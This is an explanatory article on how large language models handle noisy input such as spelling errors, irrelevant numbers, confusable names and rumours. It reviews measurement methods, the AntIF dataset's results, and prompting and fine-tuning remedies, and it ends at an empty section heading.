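# How Large Language Models Cope with Noisy Input: Spelling Errors, Stray Numbers, Confusable Entities and Rumours

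## What counts as noisy input, and how robustness is measured

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Developers first train it on a very large collection of writing to predict how a passage continues. Most then add instruction tuning, which trains the model further on pairs of instructions and good responses so that it follows a request instead of merely continuing the text. ChatGPT and similar assistants are instruction-tuned models.

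Researchers mostly test large language models on carefully written, proofread questions. The messages people actually send contain misspellings, irrelevant numbers, the name of the wrong product, and false beliefs. Researchers call these flaws noise, and they call a model robust to the extent that it still responds correctly when its input is noisy.

Noisy input is difficult partly because a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens before it reaches the model. Tokens are strings from a fixed list, such as whole common words, fragments of rarer ones, punctuation marks and spaces, and the model receives only their sequence. "Tablet" may well be a single token, but "Tablt" is probably not on the list, so the tokenizer has to assemble it from fragments that seldom appeared together in the training text. A missing letter that a person hardly notices therefore gives the model a different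 sequence. The size of the change in tokens is a poor guide to the harm it does. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a software catalogue of text changes from IBM Research, gives two examples in which a model that had picked the right answer picked a wrong one after the text was changed. One short question grew from seven tokens to nine when some of its spaces were doubled, and another stayed at twenty tokens when "of" became "off".

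### Three kinds of noise

A question about a medicine dose might read, "A patient takes one 250 mg tablet four times a day. How many milligrams is that in a day?" The answer is 1,000.

Garbling noise changes the form of the text but leaves its meaning recoverable. If a question about a daily dose says "A pateint takes one 250 mg tablt four tmies a day", the model should ignore the misspellings and answer 1,000 mg.

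Added noise is extra text alongside an intact question. It may be true but irrelevant ("Her husband takes 400 mg of something else") or false ("My neighbour says it comes to 750"). The model should ignore the addition, or at least not let it change the answer, which is still 1,000.

Altering noise changes the meaning of a question and therefore the correct response. If 250 becomes 500, the answer is 2,000. A model that still gives 1,000 is wrong, perhaps because the original question was in its training text. A direct answer can also be a mistake when the question contains a false premise, which is a false statement that the question assumes. An example is "Since one 250 mg tablet four times a day makes 2,000 mg, how many days will 10,000 mg last?" The model has to point out the error and work from the correct figure of 1,000 mg, which gives ten days instead of five.

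The size of an edit does not determine whether readers can recover the original meaning. Dropping the "m" from "250 mg" gives an implausible 250 g tablet, and most readers would guess the intended dose. Dropping the zero instead gives a plausible 25 mg tablet and changes the correct answer to 100. Nobody could tell from the text that anything was missing. A test that treated this edit as a harmless typing error would mark the correct answer wrong.

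Sorting noise by content is more common than sorting it by its effect on the question, but the same type of content can have different effects. AntIF, a 2025 dataset, covers typing errors, numbers, confusable entities and rumours. A number, for instance, can be an irrelevant addition or can replace a figure that the question needs.

### How common noise is in real messages

The measured rates of noisy input come from small samples of chatbot messages and large but older logs of web searches. The definitions differ, but the rates for plain misspelling agree fairly well. In *WaLLM*, Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues (2025) ran a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp and coded a sample of the typed queries by hand. They found that 9% contained spelling errors and 11% were lists of keywords instead of sentences. The sample is limited because it covers about 55 of the 96 people recruited through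 the researchers' personal contacts in Pakistan, Sudan and African diaspora communities in the United States, and because 6% of the users sent 80% of the queries.

The figure is similar for search engines, on a far larger scale. Google reported in 2021 that one search query in ten contains a misspelling. *Comparative Analysis of Online Health Queries* (Jadhav, Andrews and colleagues, 2014) examined more than 100 million searches that led people to the Mayo Clinic's health pages between 2011 and 2013. About 12% of all searches had a spelling mistake, but the share rises to 31% if each distinct query is counted only once, presumably because the most popular queries are short and usually spelled correctly. The study checked words against a dictionary of 275,270 entries, so it could have counted a drug name missing from the dictionary as an error.

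Wider definitions of noise give higher rates. In *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 examined 500 real inputs from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and found typing errors, grammar mistakes or unrelated content in more than 40% of them. That figure combines garbled text with added text, and a separate rate for added text is harder to find. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that counted words instead of messages. Roughly a quarter of the words in text messages departed from standard spelling, and a quarter of the tokens on Twitter fell outside a standard vocabulary. The same vocabulary check flagged 17% of tokens in edited English, so much of the Twitter figure must come from names and new words rather than mistakes.

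The best estimate of how often altering noise occurs concerns false premises. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) labelled by hand 100 questions from WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT, and found that about 13% rested on a false premise. With so few questions, sampling error alone allows a range of about 8% to 21%. Earlier datasets of natural questions had higher rates: 21% in one from 2021, and 25% in the one Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) collected for *CREPE* from an online forum where people ask for simple explanations. The gap may arise because forum users often ask about things they know little about, and Wang, Shwartz and Gonen expect higher rates in medicine and law for the same reason. These rates cover questions whose premises are false as the user wrote them. They don't measure how often people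 mistype a dose or a date without leaving a trace, which the logs can hardly show because nothing in the message reveals the error.

Real queries can also leave out necessary context, as about 22% did in the WhatsApp sample. One user wrote only "can you give me a range". Benchmark questions nearly always include the context they need.

### How a perturbation test works

Real messages seldom come with a known right answer, so researchers usually start with clean questions that do have one and add the noise themselves. Each change, called a perturbation, is controlled and meant to imitate something users do.

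A simple program can make many perturbations by rule. In the typing-error rule that Ryu and colleagues use, each word has a fixed chance of being selected. The program then makes one of three changes to each selected word: it replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, swaps two adjacent letters, or deletes a letter. It leaves words of one or two letters unchanged. Anyone can reproduce the same errors in the same places by fixing the program's random-number seed.

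Alternatively, a language model can rewrite the question with human-looking mistakes, or in the voice of a hurried customer. This can give more natural text, but a second request may produce a different rewrite, and models tend to write too well. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) had several models play chatbot users in the same situations as real people. The real users' messages had an error rate of 9.17 on an automatic grammar checker, while those from GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 scored between about 2 and 3. GPT-5.2 came closer, at 6.5 or 9.9 depending on the character it played, but it wrote at least four times as many words per conversation as the real users.

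The next step is to check that the original answer still holds. Tran gave 313 pairs of original and changed texts to a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, and asked whether the two meant the same. Changes to layout and padding passed every time. Edits to words, such as typing errors and dropped function words, passed 74% of the time. Control changes that do alter the content passed 15% of the time, so the model could detect changes in meaning to some degree, but it was not strict. For example, it accepted as equivalent a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". The pairs came from only six source texts, which were enough to reveal two faults in the software but too few to certify that any one perturbation preserves meaning.

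A change to the input can keep its meaning but look unlike anything a person would type. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) therefore includes naturalness ratings from people and from a language model for text with typing errors at rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. Its error generator, which imitates human typing, produced more natural sentences than a naive one in all seven languages that people rated, but sentences looked less natural as the error rate rose.

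Altering noise needs a different check, because the tester has to write a new correct answer for every changed question. The test also needs to include ordinary questions, because otherwise a model that objected to every premise would get full marks. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, came close to doing this when Wang, Shwartz and Gonen gave it statements about cancer to verify, along with all their reference passages. It rejected all 100 false statements but accepted only 8 of the 116 true ones.

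Finally, the tester runs the clean and noisy versions through the same model and compares the results question by question. This is necessary because models differ even on clean input. Ryu and colleagues asked four models to judge whether a passage supported person A, person B or neither in a question that invites a stereotype. On clean passages, Llama-3.1-8B chose B about twice as often as A, whereas GPT-5.4 chose them almost equally. The researchers therefore counted how many of each model's decisions changed from its own clean ones. With typing errors in about 30% of words, 1.2% of decisions changed for Gemma-4-12B and 10.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Counting changed decisions requires no answer key, but a model that gives the same wrong answers both times gets a perfect score.

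### Accuracy drop and interference error rate

Two measures use the answer key. The accuracy drop is accuracy on clean input minus accuracy on noisy input, in percentage points. The interference error rate (IER) is the share of a model's correct answers on clean input that become wrong when noise is added.

Suppose a model answers 250 questions and gets 200 right when the input is clean. When noise is added, it gets 50 of those 200 wrong and correctly answers 20 that it had missed.

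| | Right under noise | Wrong under noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong when clean | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 170 | 80 | 250 |

The IER is 50 out of 200, or 25%. Accuracy falls from 200 out of 250 (80%) to 170 out of 250 (68%), a drop of 12 percentage points. The two measures differ because the accuracy drop subtracts the repaired answers from the broken ones, (50 − 20) / 250, while the IER ignores the repaired answers. If the noise had repaired all 50 of the questions that the model first missed, accuracy would have stayed at 80%, but the IER would still have been 25%.

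Which figure matters depends on the use. A company choosing between two models for a million routine queries may care mostly about the total number of correct answers. But a patient whose question is among the 50 isn't helped by someone else's question being among the 20.

### What a stable average can hide

Answers can change even when the input has no added noise, because models commonly choose each token with some randomness. The same clean question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. If the model in the example always gets 180 of the 250 questions right, always gets 30 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 40, it will average 200 right answers. Over two clean runs, about 10 of those 40 questions will go from right to wrong and about 10 from wrong to right. Accuracy stays about the same, but the apparent IER is about 10 out of 200, or 5%. A careful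 test therefore repeats the clean run to measure how much answers change without noise.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, used this control in a large experiment on added noise. They generated pseudo-words, random strings of three to eight letters with recognisable English filtered out, and placed about 10,000 tokens of them before each question. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions across academic subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Eight models answered every question 20 times without the pseudo-words and 20 times with them, which gave each question a success rate in each condition and a difference between the two.

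The researchers then averaged those changes in two ways. The plain average, in which gains and losses cancel, is the accuracy drop with its sign reversed. The other, which they call instability, averages the absolute values of the changes, so gains and losses both add to it. They also report the mean loss among the tenth of questions with the largest losses.

The pseudo-words raised gpt-5.5's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 0.3 points, but its instability was 4.6 points. To estimate how much of this instability was due to chance, Zhang and colleagues randomly drew mock "clean" and "noisy" groups from the clean runs alone and repeated the calculation. This gave 2.2 points, leaving 2.4 points attributable to the noise. Among the worst-hit tenth of questions, the observed loss was 20.6 points, of which chance accounted for 10.6. Without this control, the noise would have appeared to do about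 twice as much damage.

Other models did worse. Mistral-Large-3's average accuracy on GPQA fell by only 3 points, but on its worst-hit tenth it fell by 53.2 points after correction for chance. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite improved on GPQA by 8.5 points overall when nonsense was put in front of the questions, but still lost 21.5 points on its worst-hit tenth.

The text of a question mostly does not show beforehand whether noise will affect a model's success rate on it. Across pairs of models, the changes in success rate on individual MMLU-Pro questions had an average correlation of zero. Chance does not explain this lack of agreement, because when Zhang and colleagues split one model's runs into two halves, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73. Each model has its own weak spots, which persist from run to run. How much a model's answers to a question varied in clean runs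 modestly predicted the size of the change under noise, but barely predicted its direction.

These results come from models with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set to its lowest level. When the researchers told gpt-4.1, which has no built-in reasoning mode, to think step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 points to 1.3, and the loss in the worst tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4. For gpt-5.4, even a low reasoning setting removed much of the effect, though some questions were still badly degraded at the highest setting. The figures above therefore probably overstate the risk for a model that reasons before it answers.

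Gains and losses that nearly cancel can also hide the effects of garbling noise. In Tran's tests on 1,172 school science questions, swapping easily confused words ("of" for "off", "their" for "there") lowered models' accuracy by 0.85 percentage points on average, or about ten questions, but around fifty answers changed on each model. The tests took each model's highest-ranked choice, with no random sampling, so these changes were not run-to-run chance. Gains and losses do not always nearly cancel, however. In the experiment by Ryu and colleagues, noise turned neutral judgements into biased ones far more often than the reverse, by as much as 120 to one.

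### Why results from different studies are hard to compare

Tran built the catalogue because each research group writes its own code for making noise, so "typos" may not mean the same edit in two different studies. The catalogue defines 68 perturbations in 11 families. Each perturbation has a name, fixed settings and, if it involves randomness, a seed. The families include changes to letters, words and layout, paraphrases, text placed before the question, and a control that returns the text unchanged.

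Typing errors alone can be simulated in three ways. One method puts character-level errors into words. Another imitates how people mistype, with slips to neighbouring keys, common misspellings, doubled or dropped letters and missing spaces. The third uses a language model to write the errors. A paper could call any of these "typos", but the accuracy drop it reports could depend on which method it used.

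The amount of noise also varies, even at the same nominal intensity. Ryu and colleagues set every kind of noise to 0.3 and then measured how many tokens changed. The share was 16% when the noise removed punctuation and capitals, 25 to 29% for typing errors and informal spelling, and 47% for a mixture. The order of edits matters too. Capitalizing each word of "hello world" and then removing the space gives "HelloWorld", but removing the space first gives "Helloworld", which a tokenizer may split differently.

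Shared definitions would make clear what the edit was, but papers could still differ in their choice of model, prompt wording and scoring method. In the 250-question example, accuracy drops by 12 points and the IER is 25%. A paper could instead report that accuracy fell by 15% of its original value (12 out of 80), or that 28% of the questions changed between right and wrong (70 out of 250). A reader who saw these four numbers in four papers might take them for four different results. The catalogue is also meant for changes that preserve meaning, so it offers little to a researcher who wants to change the dose in a question or add a false premise.

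## AntIF: four kinds of interference in one dataset

AntIF, short for Anti-interference Dataset, consists of 4,955 English test questions, each with distracting text that a language model wrote for it. In *AntIF*, Luo, Hou and colleagues (2025) explain how they built the dataset, test eleven open models (models whose weights anyone can download), and try two remedies, different prompts and fine-tuning.

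The AntIF paper calls noise "interference". Its opening example is a word problem about a changing number of passengers, with an added remark that four passengers were standing because there were no free seats. Those four are already among the passengers, so the remark doesn't affect the answer, but a model included them in its calculation and got the answer wrong.

### Four kinds of added text

Every item has a context, such as a Wikipedia passage or the facts of a word problem, and a question about it. The test prompt gives the whole context, then the interference, then the question. All four kinds of interference therefore add noise after the context without introducing misspellings, gaps or changed figures into it, and the right answer should stay the same.

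Number interference adds figures that the calculation doesn't need. In one problem, Patrick sells 15 cups of lemonade an hour at $0.50 each for four hours, then 10 cups an hour at $0.60 each for two hours, which earns him $42. The irrelevant figures are the 5 cups of iced tea his friend sold each hour at $1.00 each over the same period, and the 3 cups of water his dog drank each hour. A model that adds the friend's earnings to Patrick's will answer $72.

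Type interference adds a fact about another entity of the same type, which the model has to keep separate from the entity in the question. For example, one question is whether the new Mercedes A-Class has front-wheel drive, and according to the passage, it does. The added fact is about the BMW 1 Series, a competitor with rear-wheel drive.

Spelling interference adds text about something whose name looks similar to the one in the question. Its name is the most misleading of the four, because the question itself contains no typing errors. In one item the question is about Bubblegum Alley in San Luis Obispo, California, and the added text introduces "Bubblemum Alley", a tourist attraction that people supposedly mistake for it. Luo and colleagues intend this to imitate slips of fast typing, such as "desert" for "dessert". But if a user asks where Bubblemum Alley is, a good assistant will assume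 that they mean Bubblegum Alley, whereas in AntIF the model has to treat the two as different places and ignore Bubblemum Alley. A model could therefore do well on these items and still cope badly with typing errors.

Rumour interference adds a plausible falsehood. One question asks whether Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers was from England, and the expected answer is Childers. The added text reports a rumour that Childers claimed to be from Ireland despite being born in England. This rumour is easy to resist because the text labels it as one and repeats that he was born in England. Luo and colleagues label rumours deliberately, explaining that a rumour not marked as untrue may change the answer to the question. Their rumour results are therefore a poor guide to how models handle falsehoods that a user states as fact.

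The similar names were also meant to show whether a model had memorised its test questions. The design can't show this, because the right answer is the same with and without interference, so a model that recalls it from training will look robust. Noise that changes the right answer would be a better test. For instance, a new price for Patrick's lemonade would make the memorised $42 wrong.

### Four agents that write and check the items

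Distractions made from templates tend to be repetitive, so Luo and colleagues had language models write the distractions instead. They divided the work among four agents, each a language model prompted to do one job.

The first agent, GPT-3.5-turbo, receives the context, question and answer and writes the interference, following separate instructions for each kind. GPT-4 does the other three jobs. As the filter, it identifies what the question is about, then rates how relevant, credible and distracting the new text is. It rejects text that gives away the answer or is the wrong kind of interference. As the answerer, it receives the context with the interference and answers the question without being warned that anything is wrong. As the judge, it compares this answer with the reference answer, and the item enters the dataset only if it decides that the two agree.

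Luo and colleagues began with mathematics and then applied the same procedure to four other subjects.

| Subject | Source of the questions | Items |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several Wikipedia passages) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from Google searches) | 1,528 |
| Mathematics | GSM8K (primary-school word problems) | 1,321 |
| Medicine | MedQA (questions from medical licensing exams) | 939 |
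| Science | ScienceQA (questions in physics, chemistry, biology and other sciences) | 807 |
| Law | Consumer Contracts QA (questions about the terms of consumer contracts) | 360 |

The mathematics items cover all four kinds of interference. The other subjects mostly test reading and reasoning rather than calculation, so they have spelling, type and rumour interference but no added numbers.

Judges with at least a bachelor's degree then checked 1,464 pieces of interference, 366 of each kind, and passed those they thought would not affect the original answer. They passed 97% of the type interference, 92% of the numbers and 90% of the spelling interference, but only 82% of the rumours. These rates work out to 1,321 passes, exactly the number of mathematics items in AntIF, so it looks as if the judges checked the mathematics items and Luo and colleagues removed the 143 failures. If so, the 3,634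 items in other subjects may have had no human check. If the rumours in those items fail equally often, nearly one in five would change the right answer, and a model whose answer reflected the change would be marked wrong.

These failures also show a limit of the GPT-4 test, because the rejected items had all passed it. When GPT-4 gives the original answer despite the interference, at least one model can still reach that answer, but the answer may no longer be right. If the added text changes the correct answer, GPT-4 may overlook this and let a faulty item through.

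The filtering also removed from AntIF the additions that misled GPT-4, which were presumably some of the most distracting, and the questions that GPT-4 would have got wrong even without interference. Accuracy therefore probably drops less on AntIF than it would have on the same generator's unfiltered text. GPT-4's own score would mean very little, since it has already answered every item correctly once.

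Using one model to select questions can also distort comparisons between other models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examines the reverse of AntIF's procedure, in which a model's results are used to filter for harder questions. After this filtering, models built on the same pretrained model as the filter never rose in the rankings, and the test could become unfairly hard for them. AntIF keeps the questions that GPT-4 gets right, which should instead favour GPT-4 and models that resemble it.

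A model may also have an advantage on a test it wrote. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts for translation and graded the translations by all three. On average, each model ranked itself first. Xu and colleagues still consider a leading model reliable for testing much weaker open models. AntIF is roughly such a case, because none of the eleven models in its experiments comes from OpenAI, though the strongest were not far behind GPT-4.

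### Mathematics: irrelevant numbers do the most damage

Luo and colleagues gave seven models the same word problems with and without interference. The models always output their most likely next token, and answers were limited to 2,048 tokens. The table gives clean accuracy and the accuracy drop for each kind of interference. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values set during training.

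| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Drop: numbers | Drop: type | Drop: rumour | Drop: spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.7 | 17.7 | 8.1 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.3 | 18.1 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 4.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.8 | 21.4 | 7.7 | 12.5 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 28.6 | 10.9 | 8.1 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.5 | 28.2 | 12.5 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5 | 21.4 | 16.1 | 11.7 | 10.1 |
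| Mistral-7B | 43.1 | 24.2 | 18.1 | 16.1 | 11.7 |
| Average | 75.9 | 22.8 | 11.5 | 9.6 | 7.1 |

(The paper prints a spelling drop of 10.88 points for Qwen2.5-7B, but its own accuracies give 10.08, and so does its average.)

Irrelevant numbers lowered every model's score the most, and similar names lowered scores the least, with average drops of 22.8 and 7.1 points. All four kinds of interference make the prompt longer, so length alone probably doesn't explain the difference. A model can use an irrelevant number directly in its calculation, whereas a name similar to Patrick's matters only if the model confuses the two people. In one problem that Mistral-7B got wrong, it had to find the number of boys in each class. It began correctly, but then included the numbers of left-handed pupils and twins in its calculation.

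The order of the other kinds is less certain. Rumours hurt Gemma-2-9B more than type interference did, and they hurt Llama-3.1-70B slightly less than similar names did. Small differences in the table come from very few problems. Luo and colleagues don't state how many problems they used, but nearly all of the percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 248, which makes one problem worth 0.4 points and the difference between rumours and similar names for Llama-3.1-70B two problems.

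The DeepSeek model had the highest accuracy on clean problems, but irrelevant numbers lowered its score by 28.2 points. It is a small Qwen model that learned step-by-step reasoning from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Such models write long solutions, so the 2,048-token limit may have cut some of them off, particularly if the irrelevant numbers gave the model more to work through. Mistral-7B's score fell less, by 24.2 points, but it started with far fewer correct answers and lost more than half of them, going from 107 to 47.

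Interference rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one. This was the least common of the four possible outcomes for all seven models, so gains and losses cancel out less here than in the pseudo-word experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

#### Larger models

The two models with 70 billion parameters or more lost 8.9 points on average over the four kinds of interference, and the five with 9 billion or fewer lost 14.3. These groups also differ in developer and training, so the two Qwen2.5 models allow a better comparison. On clean problems, the 7-billion-parameter model got 202 right and the 72-billion one 204, so on clean accuracy alone the larger model would have seemed barely worth its extra cost. Under interference, the smaller model lost 14.8 points on average and the larger one 9.3.

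The benefit of size levels off. Luo and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and found that average accuracy under interference rose by about 6.85 points between 7 and 32 billion. They describe the improvement from 32 to 72 billion as smaller. But they report an average for the 72-billion-parameter model only 6.35 points above that for the 7-billion one, so if they calculated both gains in the same way, the largest model did half a point worse than the 32-billion one.

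#### Several kinds at once

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues combined the kinds of interference, starting with similar names and then adding type interference, rumours and finally numbers. The accuracy of both models they tested fell at each step. With all four kinds present, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.46%, down from 81.45% on clean problems.

Numbers alone had already brought the model down to 60.08%, and adding the other three kinds of interference lowered accuracy by only another 1.6 points, or four problems out of 248. This is little evidence that different kinds of noise compound one another. Mistral-7B shows the same pattern, with 18.95% under numbers alone and 16.93% under all four, a difference of five problems. If the separate drops simply added up, Qwen2.5-7B would have lost 59 points instead of 23, and Mistral-7B's accuracy would have fallen below zero. The other kinds of interference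 seem to cause errors largely on problems that the models already get wrong when irrelevant numbers are present. Adding more kinds to prompts that already contain such numbers would therefore make AntIF only slightly harder.

### Medicine and law at opposite ends

Luo and colleagues tested four models outside mathematics: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and SOLAR-10.7B, an open model from the Korean company Upstage. They report the IER here instead of the accuracy drop because the models differed in how many questions they could answer without interference. The rates below are averages over the four models.

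| Subject | Type (%) | Spelling (%) | Rumour (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31.6 | 41.7 | 34.8 |
| Science | 22.9 | 27.6 | 34.1 |
| General knowledge | 12.2 | 19.5 | 18.0 |
| Law | 9.2 | 14.4 | 13.2 |

Models lost about 36% of their correct answers in medicine and 12% in law. The medical rate is higher for every model and every kind of interference. Gemma-2-2B lost more than half of its correct medical answers under each kind. The largest contrast is in Llama-3.1-8B under type interference, with an IER of 30.5% in medicine and 2.5% in law. But the legal figure comes from a small sample. If the 360 law items are divided evenly among the three kinds, there are about 120 of each, and 2.5% is two or three answers.

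Luo and colleagues attribute the trouble in specialised subjects to technical terms, which make similar names easier to confuse. This may well partly explain the result for medicine, where spelling interference has the highest average rate, but law has technical terms too. A more likely reason for the contrast is that a question about a consumer contract includes the contract, so a model can find the answer in the text, while a medical licensing question typically describes a patient and relies on the model's medical knowledge. A small model that lacks that knowledge may still guess right on the clean version, and almost any change to the prompt could then make it guess differently. Luo and colleagues give no clean accuracies for these subjects, so it is hard to tell how many of the correct medical answers were guesses. AntIF's law items all come from one narrow kind of task, so they don't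 show that models are safe to use on noisy legal questions in general.

Similar names, which did the least damage in mathematics, had the highest average IER in medicine, law and general knowledge. Names hardly affect the arithmetic in a word problem, but they often determine the answer to a factual question. When a question about Teflon came with text about Tefal, the cookware brand, Mistral-7B put information about Tefal into its answer. In medicine, Mistral-7B's IER under spelling interference was 45.6%, twice its rate under type interference. However, rumours did slightly more damage than similar names to Llama-3.1-8B in medicine, and type interference did slightly more to Gemma-2-2B.

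Science was the only subject in which rumours were the worst kind of interference on average, with rates of 52.0% for Gemma-2-2B and 43.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Some of these errors may come from flawed items, since the human judges rejected many of the rumours in mathematics. A rumour can also cause an error without convincing the model. When asked for the title of a book, Mistral-7B recognised the added rumour as false, but spent its answer refuting it and never gave the title. A user would find this answer useless even if every statement in it were true. In a genetics question, Mistral-7B confused two entities of the same kind, assigning hibiscus gene symbols to another plant, the scarlet rosemallow.

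The ranking of models also depends on the subject. Relative to its performance on clean problems, Mistral-7B lost much more than Llama-3.1-8B in mathematics, but its average IER in the other four subjects was lower, 18.7% against 23.1%. SOLAR-10.7B, the largest of the four models, had the lowest average, 14.3%, and Gemma-2-2B, the smallest, had the highest, 36.9%. Llama and Mistral, however, are too close in size for size to explain the difference between them. A developer choosing a model for a medical service could learn little about its robustness from a noisy mathematics test.

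### Answers that were unstable to begin with

Luo and colleagues suspected that interference does the most harm where a model is already unsure. To test this, they gave Mistral-7B the clean questions from GSM8K, HotpotQA and BoolQ five times each. They called a question stable if the model got it right every time and unstable if it got it right one to four times. They then added rumours and numbers.

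| Questions | GSM8K: IER (%) | HotpotQA: IER (%) | BoolQ: IER (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in all five clean runs | 35.4 | 26.2 | 20.3 | 27.3 |
| Right in one to four clean runs | 56.5 | 64.3 | 38.3 | 53.0 |

The unstable questions have almost twice the error rate, but part of that difference is ordinary run-to-run variation. Every question in the unstable group has such variation, and those that Mistral-7B gets right half the time would show an IER of about 50% even without interference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in comparisons between two models, run-to-run variation typically matters more than variation from the choice of questions.

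Luo and colleagues report no further clean runs as a control, so the better evidence of harm is the 27.3% on stable questions. A model that was right five times out of five will sometimes fail on the sixth try, but is unlikely to do so on more than a quarter of questions. Interference therefore causes errors even on questions the model had been answering reliably, most often in mathematics.

Someone running a service can still get a useful warning by asking the model the same clean question several times. This takes only computing time, and if the answers differ, the model needs help with that question whether or not the user adds noise. But consistent answers don't guarantee that the model will resist interference.

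### Telling the model to ignore what is irrelevant

The simplest remedy is a better prompt. Luo and colleagues tested four prompting methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using the mathematics problems. One tells the model to ignore irrelevant information. Chain-of-thought prompting has it reason step by step, least-to-most prompting has it solve the simpler parts of a problem before the harder ones, and progressive-hint prompting gives it more and more clues as it works. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 248, calculated from their percentages.

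| Prompt | Clean | Type | Spelling | Rumour | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 189 | 162 | 175 | 169 | 118 |
| Ignore irrelevant information | 193 | 163 | 178 | 172 | 120 |
| Chain of thought | 195 | 168 | 173 | 171 | 112 |
| Least to most | 198 | 173 | 179 | 167 | 112 |
| Progressive hints | 196 | 164 | 173 | 168 | 107 |

Luo and colleagues favour the instruction to ignore irrelevant information, the only prompt that raised accuracy in every column. They conclude that when interference disrupts a calculation, filtering it out works better than analysing the problem for longer. But the gains are tiny. Under number interference, accuracy rose from 47.58% to 48.38%, or from 118 correct answers to 120.

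*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of such a score as the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the proportion of n independent questions that the model answers correctly. For 118 out of 248 it is 3.2 percentage points, so another sample of similar problems could easily have produced a score several points higher or lower. When two prompts are tested on the same problems, Miller recommends comparing the results problem by problem, which removes much of this uncertainty. Luo and colleagues report only totals, which don't allow this comparison. In the most favourable case, the instruction corrected two answers and spoiled none. If the instruction had no effect and each changed answer were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, two changes would both be gains a quarter of the time.

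The instruction didn't make the model more robust to numbers either. With it, the model solved four more clean problems but only two more with irrelevant numbers, so the accuracy drop grew from 28.6 points to 29.4. This looks more like a slight general improvement than a new ability to filter out noise. Across all four kinds of interference, the instruction added nine correct answers out of 992. Least-to-most prompting added seven. It helped more against type interference but reduced accuracy against numbers.

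The argument that more analysis does harm has somewhat more support, because all three prompts that call for it produced fewer correct answers than the plain prompt under number interference. Progressive hints did worst, with eleven fewer correct answers, or 4.4 points. Without the problem-by-problem results, it is unclear whether a repeat would show the same drop. These prompts helped on clean problems, which is where a developer would normally test them. A team that tested least-to-most prompting only on clean problems would have seen nine extra correct answers and missed the six lost when users included irrelevant figures.

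In an earlier experiment, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a larger benefit from the same idea. They added one irrelevant sentence to each word problem and told the model that it could ignore irrelevant information. On 4,000 problems, the accuracy of an OpenAI model with chain-of-thought prompting rose from 72.4% to 77.8%. The problems were variants of only 100 originals, so they give less evidence than 4,000 independent problems would. Shi and colleagues also included a worked example in each prompt and used an older model. The instruction may help some models in some settings, but Luo and colleagues' result is too small to count as further support.

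### Fine-tuning Mistral-7B

Luo and colleagues had more success with training. They chose Mistral-7B because its low accuracy on clean questions left the most room for improvement, and they used LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The training questions from HotpotQA and BoolQ contained similar names, type interference and rumours, while those from GSM8K contained mainly irrelevant numbers. The tests used questions from the same three datasets, both clean and with interference.

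Accuracy under interference rose by an average of 17%. Clean accuracy rose by 8 to 9% on HotpotQA and BoolQ and stayed about the same on GSM8K. Luo and colleagues count this as an extra benefit, since fine-tuning can make a model worse at what it could already do. But it also means the 17% doesn't measure robustness alone, because a model trained on HotpotQA questions will be better at answering them with or without noise.

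A rough calculation separates the two effects. If the percentages are points and the GSM8K score didn't move, clean accuracy rose by 5 to 6 points on average across the three datasets, and the gap between clean and noisy accuracy narrowed by about 11 points. Some of that narrowing may not come from the interference in the training data. Ordinary training could have taught Mistral-7B to give short, direct answers, which would help most on noisy questions, where the untrained model sometimes digressed to refute a rumour.

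Training a second copy of the model on the same questions without interference would settle the matter. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, made that comparison with synthetic word problems and a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The copy trained on clean problems solved 82% of clean test problems but only 36% of those with distractors, so practice alone clearly wasn't enough. A copy trained with many distractors solved 82% and 78%. However, Yang and colleagues retrained all of the model's weights, and their training and test problems came from the same templates. Their result therefore makes it more plausible that training with interference had a real effect in Luo and colleagues' experiment, but it doesn't show how large that effect was.

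In AntIF, the interference always comes after the context and immediately before the question, so Mistral-7B could have learned during fine-tuning to ignore the last few sentences before a question, whatever they contained. This would raise its score on AntIF but do harm in practice, because people often put the most important detail last. A test with interference at the start or in the middle of the context could detect this, as could one in which the final sentences are relevant.

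### Other languages and newer models

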